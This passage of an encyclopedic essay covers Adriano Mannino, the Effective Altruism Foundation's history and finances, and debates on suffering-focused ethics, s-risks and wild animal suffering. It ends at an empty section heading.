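# Adriano Mannino and suffering-focused effective altruism in the German-speaking world

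## Mannino and the organisations he helped to build

Adriano Mannino is a Swiss philosopher who in the 2010s co-founded and presided over the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF, in German Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus). The foundation promoted effective giving in the German-speaking countries and put unusual weight on preventing suffering. According to the Parmenides Foundation's profile *Adriano Mannino*, he studied philosophy and law at the universities of Bern and Zurich and later earned a doctorate at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU). The Harvard Kennedy School lists his first degree as a B.A. from Bern.

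Mannino wrote early on about animals and human enhancement. In 2012 he published an article in Italian, "Nature, liberation, and enhancement", in a journal of antispeciesism, the position that a being's species does not by itself settle how much its interests count. Two years later he and three co-authors, including Lucius Caviola, who also co-founded EAF, published a paper on how cognitive biases can distort moral intuitions about enhancing the mind.

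### The ideas behind the organisations

Effective altruism is a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good for others with given resources. A donor who follows it compares charities by what each achieves per franc, then compares causes, such as malaria and factory farming, in the same way. The definition does not specify who counts as "others" or what counts as good.

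Mannino's circle settled the first of these questions early. *Effektiver Altruismus*, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung's web page for a project that his Swiss association ran with a German foundation, states the aim of improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible. Sentience is the capacity for conscious experience, in particular for suffering and enjoyment, so the definition included pigs and hens from the start.

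Many in the group leaned towards suffering-focused ethics, meaning moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most of these views leave room for other values. Someone who holds one can still value a happy life but think that it takes a great deal of happiness to outweigh an hour of agony. Negative utilitarianism, the strictest of them, holds that reducing suffering is the only moral aim and that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering.

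Two further terms concern the long-run future. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. An s-risk is a risk of suffering that far exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Either outcome can occur without the other. A painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe, but nobody would be left to suffer from it. A civilisation could also survive and spread through the galaxy, yet fill it with miserable minds. Which risk altruists fear more depends a good deal on how suffering-focused they are.

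### From a humanist association to a foundation

The organisations Mannino helped to build have their roots in organised secularism. The German Giordano Bruno Foundation (Giordano Bruno Stiftung, gbs) was founded in 2004 (*Die Menschheit im Anthropozän*, 2024). It promotes a humanistic and evidence-based alternative to the traditional religions, and reports more than 10,000 supporting members in *Think Tank for Humanism and Enlightenment*. GBS Schweiz, an association in Basel, was its local chapter.

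The two organisations started a joint effective altruism project. It recommended charities that the American evaluator GiveWell had rated highly, including distributors of deworming pills and malaria bed nets. It also recommended Animal Charity Evaluators, which evaluates animal charities in roughly the way GiveWell evaluates charities that fight poverty.

A second association, Effective Altruism Switzerland, existed alongside GBS Schweiz. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's published accounts, Effective Altruism Switzerland got tax-deductible status a little earlier, so some large early donors gave to it instead. Some employees then had their contracts with it, and both associations paid for the same projects.

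EAF, whose charter is dated 24 July 2015, replaced the two organisations that year. GBS Schweiz transferred all its activities and funds to the new foundation in November and has been inactive since, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved on 15 December. The German foundation kept a share in the joint project for two more years and handed it over at the end of 2017. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's later *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*, the founders chose the name because they wanted a brand under which to coordinate the effective altruism community in the German-speaking area.

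The charter, which the Effective Altruism Foundation publishes in translation, commits the foundation to using scientific methods to improve life, as far as it can, for the greatest possible number of sentient beings. It lists poverty reduction, animal suffering, international cooperation and future technologies as fields of work. The wording does not rank suffering above happiness, so a classical utilitarian, who weighs the two equally, could have signed it. The board expressed the suffering focus more plainly when Mannino left, writing of a shared aim of "reducing the suffering of all sentient beings".

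Mannino was co-president of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) in 2015 and executive director of its research group, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). He was later EAF's president. According to EAF's *ANBI Information*, a page for Dutch donors, board members serve as volunteers and can draw pay only for a separate post, so the presidency itself carried no salary. In its farewell to him, EAF called him "the main creative mind behind many of our activities", crediting him with ideas more than administration, though farewells tend to be generous.

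### Poker players, politics and research

EAF worked as an incubator. It handled accounting and fundraising centrally, while each project had its own name and audience. There were four main projects in Mannino's time. Sentience Politics, which began in 2014, campaigned for the political interests of animals. FRI studied how to reduce suffering in the long term, with growing attention to artificial intelligence. Outreach covered talks, local groups, conferences and advice to donors. The fourth, Raising for Effective Giving (REG), was the most unusual and brought in outside money from a source few charities had tried.

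REG asked professional poker players to give part of their winnings to highly cost-effective charities. GBS Schweiz founded it together with players and launched it in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. About fifty professionals joined in the first months. The case for recruiting them rested on expected value, the average of a decision's possible results, weighted by their probability. A good player calls a bet that will probably lose if the pot is large enough, and does not regret the call if it loses. The founders thought that the same reasoning applies to giving, where a donation with a small chance of a very large benefit can be worth more than one with a certain, modest result. In 2017 EAF concluded that the poker model was hard to apply to other industries.

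EAF's accounts give a fair picture of where the money went. The columns below are not directly comparable, because they show donations allocated for 2014, expenses for 2015 and income for 2016. All sums are in Swiss francs, and the 2016 figures combine the restricted donations, unrestricted donations and other income that EAF lists for each project.

| Project | 2014 (donations allocated) | 2015 (expenses) | 2016 (income) |
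|---|---|---|---|
| Raising for Effective Giving | 47,812 | 75,166 | 234,938 |
| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 112,431 | 256,877 |
| Research (from 2015, FRI) | 29,204 | 72,261 | 566,579 |
| Movement building and operations (from 2015, outreach) | 110,894 | 131,413 | 380,170 |
| Grants to other organisations | 494,935 | 728,067 | no separate figure |
| Total | 795,369 | 1,119,338 | 1,438,564 |

In the first two years, more than 60 per cent of the money was passed straight on as grants. Donors could name the international charity they wanted to support, and in 2014 the board followed every such request. This appealed to Swiss donors partly because gifts to foreign charities were tax-deductible when made through Basel.

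In 2016 donors earmarked 372,375 francs for particular projects, of which 72 per cent went to REG and Sentience Politics and 14 per cent to FRI. The board had a further 877,918 francs to distribute as it saw fit, and it gave half of that to FRI. EAF said that it considered donors' preferences as well as its own view of which projects were most effective and could use more money. Even so, the leadership evidently valued research on long-term suffering a good deal more than the donors who chose for themselves did.

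Earmarking also constrained the board less than a donor might suppose. If someone gave 1,000 francs to Sentience Politics alone, the board could move 1,000 unrestricted francs from Sentience Politics to another project, leaving the total for animals unchanged. The Effective Altruism Foundation told donors in *Our plans for 2017* that their restricted gifts might free up resources for other projects.

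FRI could not spend all its new income at once. The Foundational Research Institute's *Annual Financial Statement 2016* lists operating costs of 245,154 francs, including 105,020 for salaries, and a surplus of 315,703 francs. The increase in income shown in the table therefore went largely into reserves, and research grew more slowly than income.

From January to September 2016, EAF raised $586,400 for outside charities. Of this, $409,550 (70 per cent) went to global poverty, $90,200 to animal charities, $82,450 to work on AI safety and $4,200 to effective altruism outreach. EAF expected to raise more than $600,000 in the last quarter. Poker players remained important to this kind of fundraising. Under the heading of REG, the *EA Newsletter* (2017) reported that a matching drive by Dan Smith and Martin Crowley had brought in $1.7 million, most of it for charities that GiveWell recommended.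 Caviola puts REG's total at over $14 million, which includes money raised after Mannino's departure.

How much of this money would have gone to good causes anyway is harder to establish. In 2017 EAF passed on more than a million dollars in tax-exempt donations to effective altruism organisations, and it suspected that the tax savings had led to somewhat over $100,000 in additional giving. By that estimate, the tax service's extra money was about a tenth of the total. The proportion was probably higher for REG, since many of the players had not been looking for a charity, but some of the "money moved" may still have been donated without it.

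In 2016, Mannino's last full year at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), the organisation opened a headquarters in Berlin and doubled its staff from about 12.5 to 25 full-time posts. Its managers later wrote in the *Annual Review 2017* that EAF had expanded too quickly, without adequate long-term planning in some areas. They cut the staff to 18.5 posts, with half of the reduction coming from the spin-off of Sentience Politics. They also stopped calling EAF a think tank, the term in its charter, and chose "project incubator" instead.

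EAF gave up community building in 2018. In March 2020 FRI took the name Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), and EAF kept its own brand only as the name of its legal entities. The Effective Altruism Foundation has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024.

### Effective altruism for a German-speaking public

Much of the early outreach took place in seminar rooms. In 2014 the student groups connected with GBS Schweiz held twenty talks and meetings in Basel, eleven in Bern and nine in St. Gallen, and the association published some seventy blog posts. Mannino also reached audiences through broadcasters and newspapers. His own list of essays, talks and features includes "Mit Spenden die Welt retten" (Saving the world with donations) for the German public radio station Deutschlandfunk, "Wie Gutes tun?" (How to do good?) in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, and "Geld verdienen, um es zu verschenken"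 (Earning money in order to give it away) on ECO, a programme of the Swiss broadcaster SRF. He spoke on "How to save 10,000 lives with scientific thinking" at ETH Zurich and on "Effective Altruism for all Sentient Beings" at the University of Basel. He also appears in Google's series of recorded talks. Judging by the titles, he mainly emphasised money and scientific method, and animals to a lesser extent, and none of the titles mentions the priority of suffering over happiness.

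The joint project with the German foundation made a longer case for giving. Its web page lists no author, so the argument can be attributed to the project but not to Mannino personally. The project argues that some aid organisations achieve several orders of magnitude more than others, and that 200 euros can protect several hundred children from worm infections. Someone planning a monthly budget is therefore choosing between a future in which they keep an extra 10 per cent of their income and hundreds of people die for lack of basic supplies, and one in which they give that 10 per cent away and those people survive.

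The next step in the argument is a thought experiment by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. You walk past a pond in a 500-euro suit and see a child drowning. You can wade in safely, but the suit will be ruined. Almost everyone would wade in, and so judge that 500 euros of personal luxury matter less than a child's life. According to the argument, deciding whether to donate involves the same choice, because the money could prevent suffering and death elsewhere. The English version, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effective Altruism*, calls it "logically contradictory and irrational" to judge differently in that case.

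The charge of contradiction is too strong. A person can consistently believe that someone alone at the pond, whose rescue is sure to work, has a duty to save the child, while one donor among millions has no such duty to a stranger whom the money may not reach. Singer answers that distance and the number of other possible helpers make no moral difference. He may well be right, but that is a moral claim, and defending it takes more than logic. The pond example also doesn't settle how much to give, since there is always another child to save. The project was relaxed about this, noting that some people give 5 per cent of their income, others 10, 20 or even 50, and others everything above a certain threshold.

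Some of the sharper doubts came from insiders. In a 2017 talk, "Against Naive Effective Altruism", Caviola warned that people who apply effective altruism without reflection can neglect important interpersonal values, make bad life choices, harm themselves psychologically and, in the worst case, become fanatical. Caviola recommended keeping the philosophy while being aware of these dangers and the biases behind them.

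According to EAF, the outlets that covered it in 2016 included the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, the Swiss magazine *Beobachter* and the television channel 3sat. Over 250 people came to its conference in Berlin that October.

### The resignation

Mannino resigned as president and board member of EAF. EAF announced this in an undated statement, a week after the board had accepted his resignation. It cited strategic differences between Mannino and the foundation's management, but did not specify them. It also said that he planned to concentrate on research and writing and to co-found new projects, and that both sides wanted to avoid the conflicts of interest that might follow. The board concluded that separate projects would best serve their common goal.

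The date of his departure is known only approximately. EAF dated a "change in executive management" to the end of 2016 and mentioned a "recent leadership change" in its plans for 2017, without naming anyone. The board and the management were separate bodies, so these remarks may refer to his departure or to another change at about the same time. He had certainly left by June 2017, when the president was Lukas Gloor, who wrote on suffering-focused ethics for FRI.

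## Why preventing suffering should come before creating happy lives

Mannino argued for putting suffering first in a 2013 comment thread, before EAF existed. In July of that year, Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2013) published *Four focus areas of effective altruism* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality. He divided the young movement's work into poverty, animal suffering, the long-term future and building the movement itself. Muehlhauser wrote that many effective altruists value future people roughly as much as living ones and "therefore" think that nearly all potential value lies in the astronomical numbers of people who could populate the far future. Mannino objected to the "therefore" in comments that LessWrong keeps under *All of Adriano_Mannino's Comments + Replies*.

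Mannino accepted that future people matter equally, and he thought it irrational to give well-being less weight because it comes later (time preference). But he held that someone can care equally about everyone who will ever live without wanting to fill the universe with happy people. A doctor who cares as much about patients born in 2100 as about those in her waiting room has a reason to prevent the future patients' illnesses, but not necessarily a reason to want more patients. Mannino saw "something true and important" in the slogan "Make people happy, not happy people", though he admitted that explaining it was hard.

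### Time preference and the duty to create people

Muehlhauser had cited the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Nick Beckstead for the view that the long-term future holds nearly all potential value. On that view, preventing human extinction matters enormously because extinction would rule out an astronomical number of good lives. Mannino agreed that this conclusion fails if one discounts future people very heavily, but he thought it depends mostly on a different claim, that it is morally urgent to create people with lives worth living.

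He tested the claims by imagining two people who each hold only one of them. Anna thinks creating happy people is urgent but counts living people ten times as much as future ones. Trillions of possible lives are at stake, so dividing by ten changes little, and she still puts humanity's survival first. Ben counts everyone equally but sees nothing urgent in creating people. He may want to improve the lives of whoever will exist without minding whether there are a billion of them or a trillion.

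The test works for a fixed preference like Anna's, but not for the compound discounting that economists use. At 1 per cent a year, a life 2,000 years from now counts for less than one four-hundred-millionth of a life today, and after 100,000 years the fraction is too small for any population to make up for it. Muehlhauser deleted the "therefore" but kept the clause about future people, partly because readers with a background in economics often discount the future. Effective altruists mostly don't, and Mannino had found the real disagreement among them.

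Beckstead answered that negative utilitarians need not reject his conclusion. Nearly all possible suffering also lies in the long-term future, so they too should think that making it go well matters most, though they would attend to different aspects of it. Mannino fully agreed and called the conclusion "very obvious". He doubted an assumption in Beckstead's dissertation, that a future in which humans have great influence would be good, as most people would agree. Mannino replied that people might call such a future good, but asked whether they would call it urgent when the alternative is no life at all rather than a worse one. The answer matters a good deal in practice. He pointed out that some altruists who give suffering enough weight, such as the essayist Brian Tomasik, thought that reducing existential risk does more harm than good.

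### Why never being born is no misfortune

Mannino used his own life as an example. He wrote that it would have been no problem at all if he had never been born, but clearly a problem if he had been born into misery. He therefore saw a strong reason not to create miserable people and no comparable reason to create happy ones.

An obvious objection is that the same reasoning seems to remove the case against creating miserable lives, since a miserable child who is never conceived gains nothing, just as a happy child who is never conceived misses nothing. Defenders reply that if parents create the miserable child, someone exists who suffers and can complain of it, whereas if they don't create the happy child, no such person exists. Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding make this point in a general introduction to suffering-focused ethics, arguing that failing to prevent severe suffering leaves a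 victim, while failing to create good things does not.

Death is harder to reconcile with this view. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2023) says that, as a classical utilitarian, he once thought death was bad because it meant less conscious life. By that reasoning, not creating a happy person should be just as tragic. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated wishes that come with it. He points out that sleep interrupts consciousness every night and no one calls it a tragedy. This makes his position consistent, but it implies that a painless, unexpected death is bad mainly because of the plans it cuts short. Many people think the victim also loses the good years they would have lived.

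### From "inevitably" to "in expectation"

Mannino also had doubts about filling the universe because, as he first put it, a vastly larger population would "inevitably" include miserable lives, probably astronomical numbers of them. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that a superintelligent "singleton", a single agent in control of the future, could guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living. Wei Dai added that settling space could let people already alive keep living after the solar system's usable energy had run out, which would add an enormous amount of good life without creating new people.

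Mannino conceded that a singleton could do this. But nobody can guarantee that one will exist, or that it will be friendly if it does. He explained that he meant expansion produces an astronomical number of tortured lives in expectation. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 10²⁰ people live in the future, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that one in a million of them will live in torment. The expected number of tormented lives is then 10²⁰ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹¹, or a hundred billion.

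He also linked to a list of dystopian scenarios by Tomasik. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes dangers such as settlers spreading wild animals to other planets and computers simulating minds capable of pain. Tomasik puts the probability that colonising space would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70 per cent. That estimate leaves out happiness, and on the invented figures above, happy lives could vastly outnumber tormented ones. The expected number of miserable lives is therefore not enough to judge whether colonising space would be good or bad without a view on how to weigh happiness against suffering.

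### How much happiness for how much suffering?

Mannino took "very seriously" the view that no number of happy lives makes up for a miserable one, since he saw nothing urgent in creating happy lives. He argued that even people who disagreed should not assume that the future is good on balance, because this depends on how likely dystopias are and how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. He also warned them against optimism bias.

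Carl Shulman, who was working with Beckstead on related questions, answered with Tomasik's own estimate that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering by a factor of 2 to 50 at ordinary exchange rates between the two.

Whether the future is good on balance depends partly on how much happiness someone requires to offset suffering. Let w be this number of units of happiness per unit of suffering, so that someone with ordinary views has w = 1. Let r be the ratio of happiness to suffering in the future, measured at ordinary rates. For each unit of suffering the balance is r − w, so the future is good on balance only when r exceeds w.

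| | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 | No amount suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | good (+1) | bad (−8) | bad (−98) | bad |
| r = 50 | good (+49) | good (+40) | bad (−50) | bad |

Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight most people do needs to know whether the future will contain closer to twice as much happiness as suffering or closer to 50 times as much. If they give suffering 100 times the weight, both futures are bad, though one with 101 times as much happiness as suffering would still be good. If no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering, only removing the suffering can make the future acceptable.

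A person can hold that last position without thinking happiness is worthless. Vinding's test case, in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, is a future in which a small minority, still numbering trillions, suffers extremely and without relief. One can think that more happiness is good and still deny that it makes up for this suffering. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz took the optimistic view in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, but granted that a future with humanity may be better or worse than one without it.

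Tomasik accepted the range of 2 to 50 in the thread but called the ordinary rates behind it "insane", since they imply something like accepting a minute of medieval torture for a few days or weeks of good life. Mannino suggested instead that ordinary people are stricter than Shulman supposed. He suspected that their rates come closer to Tomasik's when they clearly see a decision as altruistic, and that they accept much more suffering only when they think of it as a matter of self-interest, which he considered confused.

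Shulman asked which cases Mannino had in mind, and gave several that point the other way. People don't favour putting down a pet that has a painful but treatable injury. They don't want to end births to prevent the pain of childbirth. They don't consider one instance of torture worse than many deaths that cut happy lives short, and they welcome children whose lives will contain some pain. Mannino didn't reply in the thread, and the evidence exchanged there favours Shulman. Still, most of his examples involve moderate pain. The torture example compares torture with the deaths of people who already exist, while Mannino's claim was about creating new people.

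David Pearce, a British philosopher who hopes to abolish suffering through biotechnology, proposed a compromise. If nobody creates any more experience below "hedonic zero", the point where experience turns unpleasant, negative utilitarians have no reason to object to what else people do with the universe. Those who care about satisfying preferences might accept a careful upward shift in everyone's mood, and classical utilitarians could fill distant space with matter engineered for pleasure. Pearce wondered whether this was too optimistic. Mannino did not respond, but what he had told Wei Dai applies here too, because the deal works only if somebody can keep all experience above zero. Tomasik suggests a more modest deal, in which suffering reducers let others spread into space in exchange for stronger safeguards against future suffering.

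### Gloor's four intuitions

Lukas Gloor, who belonged to the same circle and later became EAF's president, set out the position more fully in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). The essay presents four intuitions rather than a finished theory, and any one of them could lead someone to give suffering priority.

The argument begins with the slogan about making people happy, which goes back to the philosopher Jan Narveson. In a thought experiment, a traveller has time to visit only one of two planets. One is empty, and the traveller could create a million happy beings there. On the other, a thousand beings live in misery, and the traveller could make them happy. Many people would help the thousand. Yet most would rather see a thousand happy beings become miserable than add a million new miserable ones. People thus seem to care as much about the suffering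 of possible beings as about that of actual ones, but less about their happiness.

The two-planet example doesn't quite isolate this asymmetry, because anyone who gives priority to the worst off would make the same trip, even if they also thought it good to create happy beings. Gloor also notes that some views of this kind, by treating the addition of a happy child as neutral, have the awkward implication that adding a very happy child is no better than adding a fairly happy one.

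Gloor's discussion of torture comes closer to the kind of case Shulman had asked for. Someone who walks barefoot over hot sand to reach the sea usually thinks the swim is worth the pain. A computer might instead create separate moments of experience, with no memory or expectation of one another, using a tenth of its capacity for the pain of hot sand and the rest for the joy of swimming. It is much less clear whether to run this program, because whoever feels the pain never gets to swim. Gloor thinks the case for refusing is especially strong when the pain is as bad as torture. He concedes that some people would accept a week of torture themselves for forty years of bliss, but that doesn't entitle them to impose the same bargain on others.

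A more radical idea, familiar from Buddhism and Epicurus, is that happiness consists in the absence of suffering. In one thought experiment, a thousand monks are meditating in flawless contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all. Releasing a harmless gas that would make them euphoric until then seems nice but hardly urgent, whereas turning a thousand people's mild pain into agony would obviously matter. Gloor admits that status quo bias may explain part of this reaction, since taking euphoria away from monks who already had it might look bad. Mannino had already reported in 2013 that Tomasik found it convincing that orgasm, meditative tranquillity and the absence of consciousness were all equally good.

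Gloor also suggests that values other than preventing suffering have diminishing returns. In a thought experiment, ten billion people live in perfect happiness, and someone could multiply their number by a billion, but everyone would then experience some suffering, including moments of strong suffering. Most people would probably keep the smaller population, even though everyone in the larger one would still find life worth living. By contrast, adding another miserable being seems just as bad however many there are already. Gloor concedes that attempts to build diminishing returns into a theory tend to look arbitrary.

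### Toothaches, extinction and dust specks

Most critics object to negative utilitarianism. The philosopher Thomas Hurka imagines a choice between creating nothing and creating a world in which billions are ecstatically happy and one person has a brief toothache. Negative utilitarians have to choose nothing, which Hurka calls absurd. In *Am I NLU or NU?*, Tomasik (2013) answered examples of this kind by saying that a pinprick isn't very bad, but heaven isn't morally good either, so there is no need to create it out of nothing.

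That answer is less effective against a case in Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, a 2013 essay addressed to friends in the movement. Ord imagines people living in paradise, one of whom pricks a thumb on a rose thorn. If preventing any suffering takes absolute priority over happiness, one would have to reduce everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes to avoid the prick. The answer is weaker here because these people already exist and would lose nearly everything they enjoy. Mannino is on Ord's side in this case, since under his slogan altruists should make existing people happy.

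The argument Ord regards as the main one also applies to milder views. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness. At w = 10 this trade counts as a loss, and one ought to prevent it even though it improves every life. A defender could apply the strict rate only between different people, as Gloor's hot-sand example suggests, and let each person make their own trade-offs. That would allow most everyday choices but abandon the idea that suffering outweighs happiness wherever it occurs. Ord also doubts that a number like w means anything, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. The table above avoids this problem only by using ordinary people's rates as its scale.

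Ord's essay drew long replies. Knutsson (2016) complained that it makes strong claims without caveats or references to published work that challenges them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* adds that the essay misrepresents the philosopher Karl Popper, whose remarks on suffering inspired negative utilitarianism.

R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that negative utilitarians should want to destroy the world, since that would end all suffering. Knutsson and Vinding reply that many suffering-focused views include rights or duties that forbid killing. They add that classical utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable to this objection, because it could require killing everyone, even painfully, to make room for greater happiness. In the thread, Mannino never recommends killing anyone. But if people who never come to exist lose nothing,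 the absence of future generations can't be part of what makes extinction bad, and many readers will find that hard to accept.

Defenders often appeal to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Mannino invoked it in the thread by citing Brian Tomasik's essay *Omelas and Space Colonization*, in which Tomasik thanks him for inspiring a section. Tomasik argues that anyone who rejects Omelas should hesitate about settling space, where the proportion of suffering would probably be far higher. In *The weight of suffering*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) suspects that readers are reacting to the wrong of using a child for other people's benefit. He considers a case where the child lives in a distant country and the city's joy does not depend on the child's misery, but a rescue would mean destroying the city. There, he no longer feels that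 the joy is too little to justify leaving the child to suffer.

Mogensen nonetheless finds a better argument for the view that some lives are too terrible for any number of good ones to make up for. Call a life that falls just short of being worth living "lousy". One premise is that enough lousy lives can outweigh any group of good lives. Another is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy ones. Given some standard assumptions about comparing populations, for instance that "better than" is transitive, this also holds for a single tortured life. Let X be the existing population, Y any group of good lives and ≻ "is better than". Then, for some large enough n:

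X ≻ X + Y + n lousy lives ≻ X + Y + one tortured life

Adding both Y and the tortured life therefore makes things worse, however good the lives in Y are. Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, and says its biggest drawback is that it seems to support extinction.

The comparison between torture and lousy lives is the most disputed part of Mogensen's argument. Ord imagines a long series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each pain is only finitely worse than the next, then agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh it. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends a similar position, that enough dust specks in enough eyes are worse than one person's torture. People who can believe that can reject Mogensen's argument, but everyone else has to accept that somewhere in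 Ord's series a barely noticeable difference makes pain infinitely worse. Ord grants that a determined opponent might accept this.

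## Wild animals, farm animals and political campaigns

Mannino (2015) argued in *Humanitarian Intervention in Nature* that nature already produces enormous numbers of miserable lives. The essay appeared in the journal *Relations* as a review of *Zoopolis*, a 2011 book by Sue Donaldson and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka.

Donaldson and Kymlicka sort animals by their political relation to people. Cows, dogs and other domesticated animals are fellow citizens. Undomesticated animals that live among us, such as pigeons and rats, are "denizens", who have a right to stay but fewer claims and duties than citizens. Animals in the wilderness form sovereign communities, and humans should mostly leave them alone.

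Mannino had interviewed Kymlicka about this before writing the review. In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka compares the taking of animals' land with European colonialism and presents sovereignty as the remedy for this injustice. On this view, a lynx and a hare are both entitled to sovereignty even though one preys on the other, because both lose their home when someone clears the forest.

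Mannino called the book laudable but doubted that most wild populations can meaningfully govern themselves. Some human states fail their people so badly that outsiders may have a duty to step in, and he suspected that failed states are common in nature too. He wrote that whether humans should intervene there depends on how bad life in the wild is, whether intervention would improve it, and how far we are obliged to help.

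### Twenty cubs and a million fry

Most wild animals belong to r-selected species, which produce huge numbers of young and invest little in each. The wild animals people tend to picture, such as elephants and lions, are K-selected, meaning that they have few young and look after them. If a population stays roughly stable, on average two of a mother's n young survive to replace their parents, so the share that dies before then is 1 − 2/n. The numbers of young below come from the writer Fred Hapgood, whom Mannino quotes.

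| Animal | Young in a mother's lifetime | Share that dies before replacing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20 | 90% |
| Pigeon | 150 | 98.7% |
| Mouse | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| Trout | 20,000 | 99.99% |
| Cod | 1,000,000 | 99.9998% |

Even lionesses lose nine in ten of their cubs. Donaldson and Kymlicka regard hunger and predation as the conditions under which wild communities live, and think those communities cope with them competently. Mannino answered that if nearly everyone in an enormous human population died painfully just after birth, nobody would excuse it as a normal feature of their surroundings. He left aside the disputes of population ethics because he thought such a population would be a catastrophe on almost every view. A reader can therefore reject his views about creating happy people and still accept this argument.

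He concluded more from this arithmetic than it supports, though. It gives the number of early deaths, but not how soon they happen, how painful they are or whether the animals could feel anything. Many of the young die before hatching. If a million cod fry are each conscious for one minute, they have about 694 days of experience in total, compared with twenty years for two adults that each live ten years. If the fry are each conscious for a whole day, their total is more than 2,700 years, far more than the adults' twenty.

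Mannino offers no evidence that newly hatched fish are sentient, and neither does the philosopher Oscar Horta in his passage in GBS Schweiz's *Crucial Questions in the Debate about Humanitarian Intervention in Nature*, an earlier sketch of the same argument. Horta counts the dying young among "the sentient beings who come to existence". A year after the review, Mannino co-wrote a paper that set a higher standard of evidence, *Fundamental rights for primates* (Fasel, Blattner and colleagues, 2016). It lists signs of pain such as a central nervous system, opioid receptors, a weaker response under painkillers, and a willingness to trade off avoiding pain against food or other goals. Monkeys and apes meet all its criteria. To the question of whether insects might be next in line for rights, the paper answers that someone would first have to show which other animals have the relevant characteristics.

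A small chance of sentience could still matter a great deal. If there is one chance in a thousand that cod fry can suffer, the expected number of sufferers is about a thousand for every two fish that survive. That is a good reason to study whether cod fry and insects can suffer. But a small chance doesn't support Mannino's description of inaction as a "certain" catastrophe, at least where the young of such species make up most of the victims.

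### Fallibility and the zoo

Donaldson and Kymlicka warn that humans often misjudge when and how to intervene in nature. Mannino replied that people have no bad record of intervening for the animals' own sake. That is weak reassurance, since hardly anyone has tried it on a large scale. His stronger point was that doing nothing also has victims, whom people tend to overlook because they judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts.

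He also thought it hard to make things much worse when almost all the young already die horribly. Here he confused the share of young that die with the number that die. If people doubled a frog population's food supply and the frogs had twice as many tadpoles, the share that died would barely change, but the number of deaths would double. Kymlicka had described a similar danger in the interview. He said that if humans feed one species, it multiplies and harms others, which humans then have to protect, until they are managing the whole wilderness as a zoo.

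Kymlicka thinks the zoo would be wrong even if it worked, because wild animals have a right to live in their own way. He accepts help that doesn't lead to permanent control, such as a hiker making a noise to save an animal from a predator, or people vaccinating wildlife against a devastating new parasite. But protecting the sparrow in his garden from every hawk would mean putting it in a cage.

Mannino found no clear line between occasional and systematic help. If the hiker ought to save one animal, they presumably ought to save the next one too. He also rejected the suggestion that wild animals "vote with their feet" for independence when they avoid people, arguing that they can't compare their lives with the alternatives. He thought an animal being eaten alive would probably prefer human management if it could understand the choice.

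That last reply applies better to a starving hatchling than to a healthy adult elephant. Kymlicka points out that zoo animals often try to escape even though they have food and shelter, and that we know little about what makes life in the wild go well. But he conceded that the case for sovereignty is weak for species that produce huge numbers of young and abandon them, and that their situation looks like "an on-going moral tragedy". A practical worry remained, because fish, birds and mammals eat those tadpoles, and people who reduced their number might have to feed the predators. In the podcast episode *Politics with Will Kymlicka* (Hirtenfelder 2023), he still includes self-government by wild animals among his models of animal politics.

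### From a duty to help to small trials

Some moral theories forbid harming others but require little in the way of helping them. Mannino argued that if harming a piglet is wrong because it is bad for the piglet, then there is also some reason to save a piglet drowning in a pond, since drowning is bad for it too. He added that people who had to choose moral rules without knowing whose place they would occupy would want strong duties to help.

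These arguments work against anyone who sees no reason to help animals, but they don't settle how much harm a rescuer may cause. Mannino accepted that any large intervention would hurt some animals. The earlier GBS Schweiz post compares this with the trolley problem. Most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills fewer people, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. On that view, unintended harm to some animals may be acceptable even though using them as a means is not. Mannino also appealed to caution, writing that helping is "certainly no moral error" while failing to help might be a serious one. That is true of the hiker's shout, but a fertility programme that went wrong could also be a serious error.

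His practical proposal was much more cautious than talk of humanitarian intervention might suggest. He wanted a large research programme in "welfare biology", the study of how well animals' lives go, followed by a long phase of small trials. Depending on the results, larger interventions might follow, such as fertility control across species or a gradual shift from r-selected animals to K-selected ones. One early step he recommended was David Pearce's plan for lifelong healthcare for free-living elephants.

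People's fallibility is not a reason to oppose the research, since research is how they would find out what works. The elephants are a less useful test because they are few, slow to breed and plainly sentient. Success with them would reveal little about how to help fish.

### Sentience Politics

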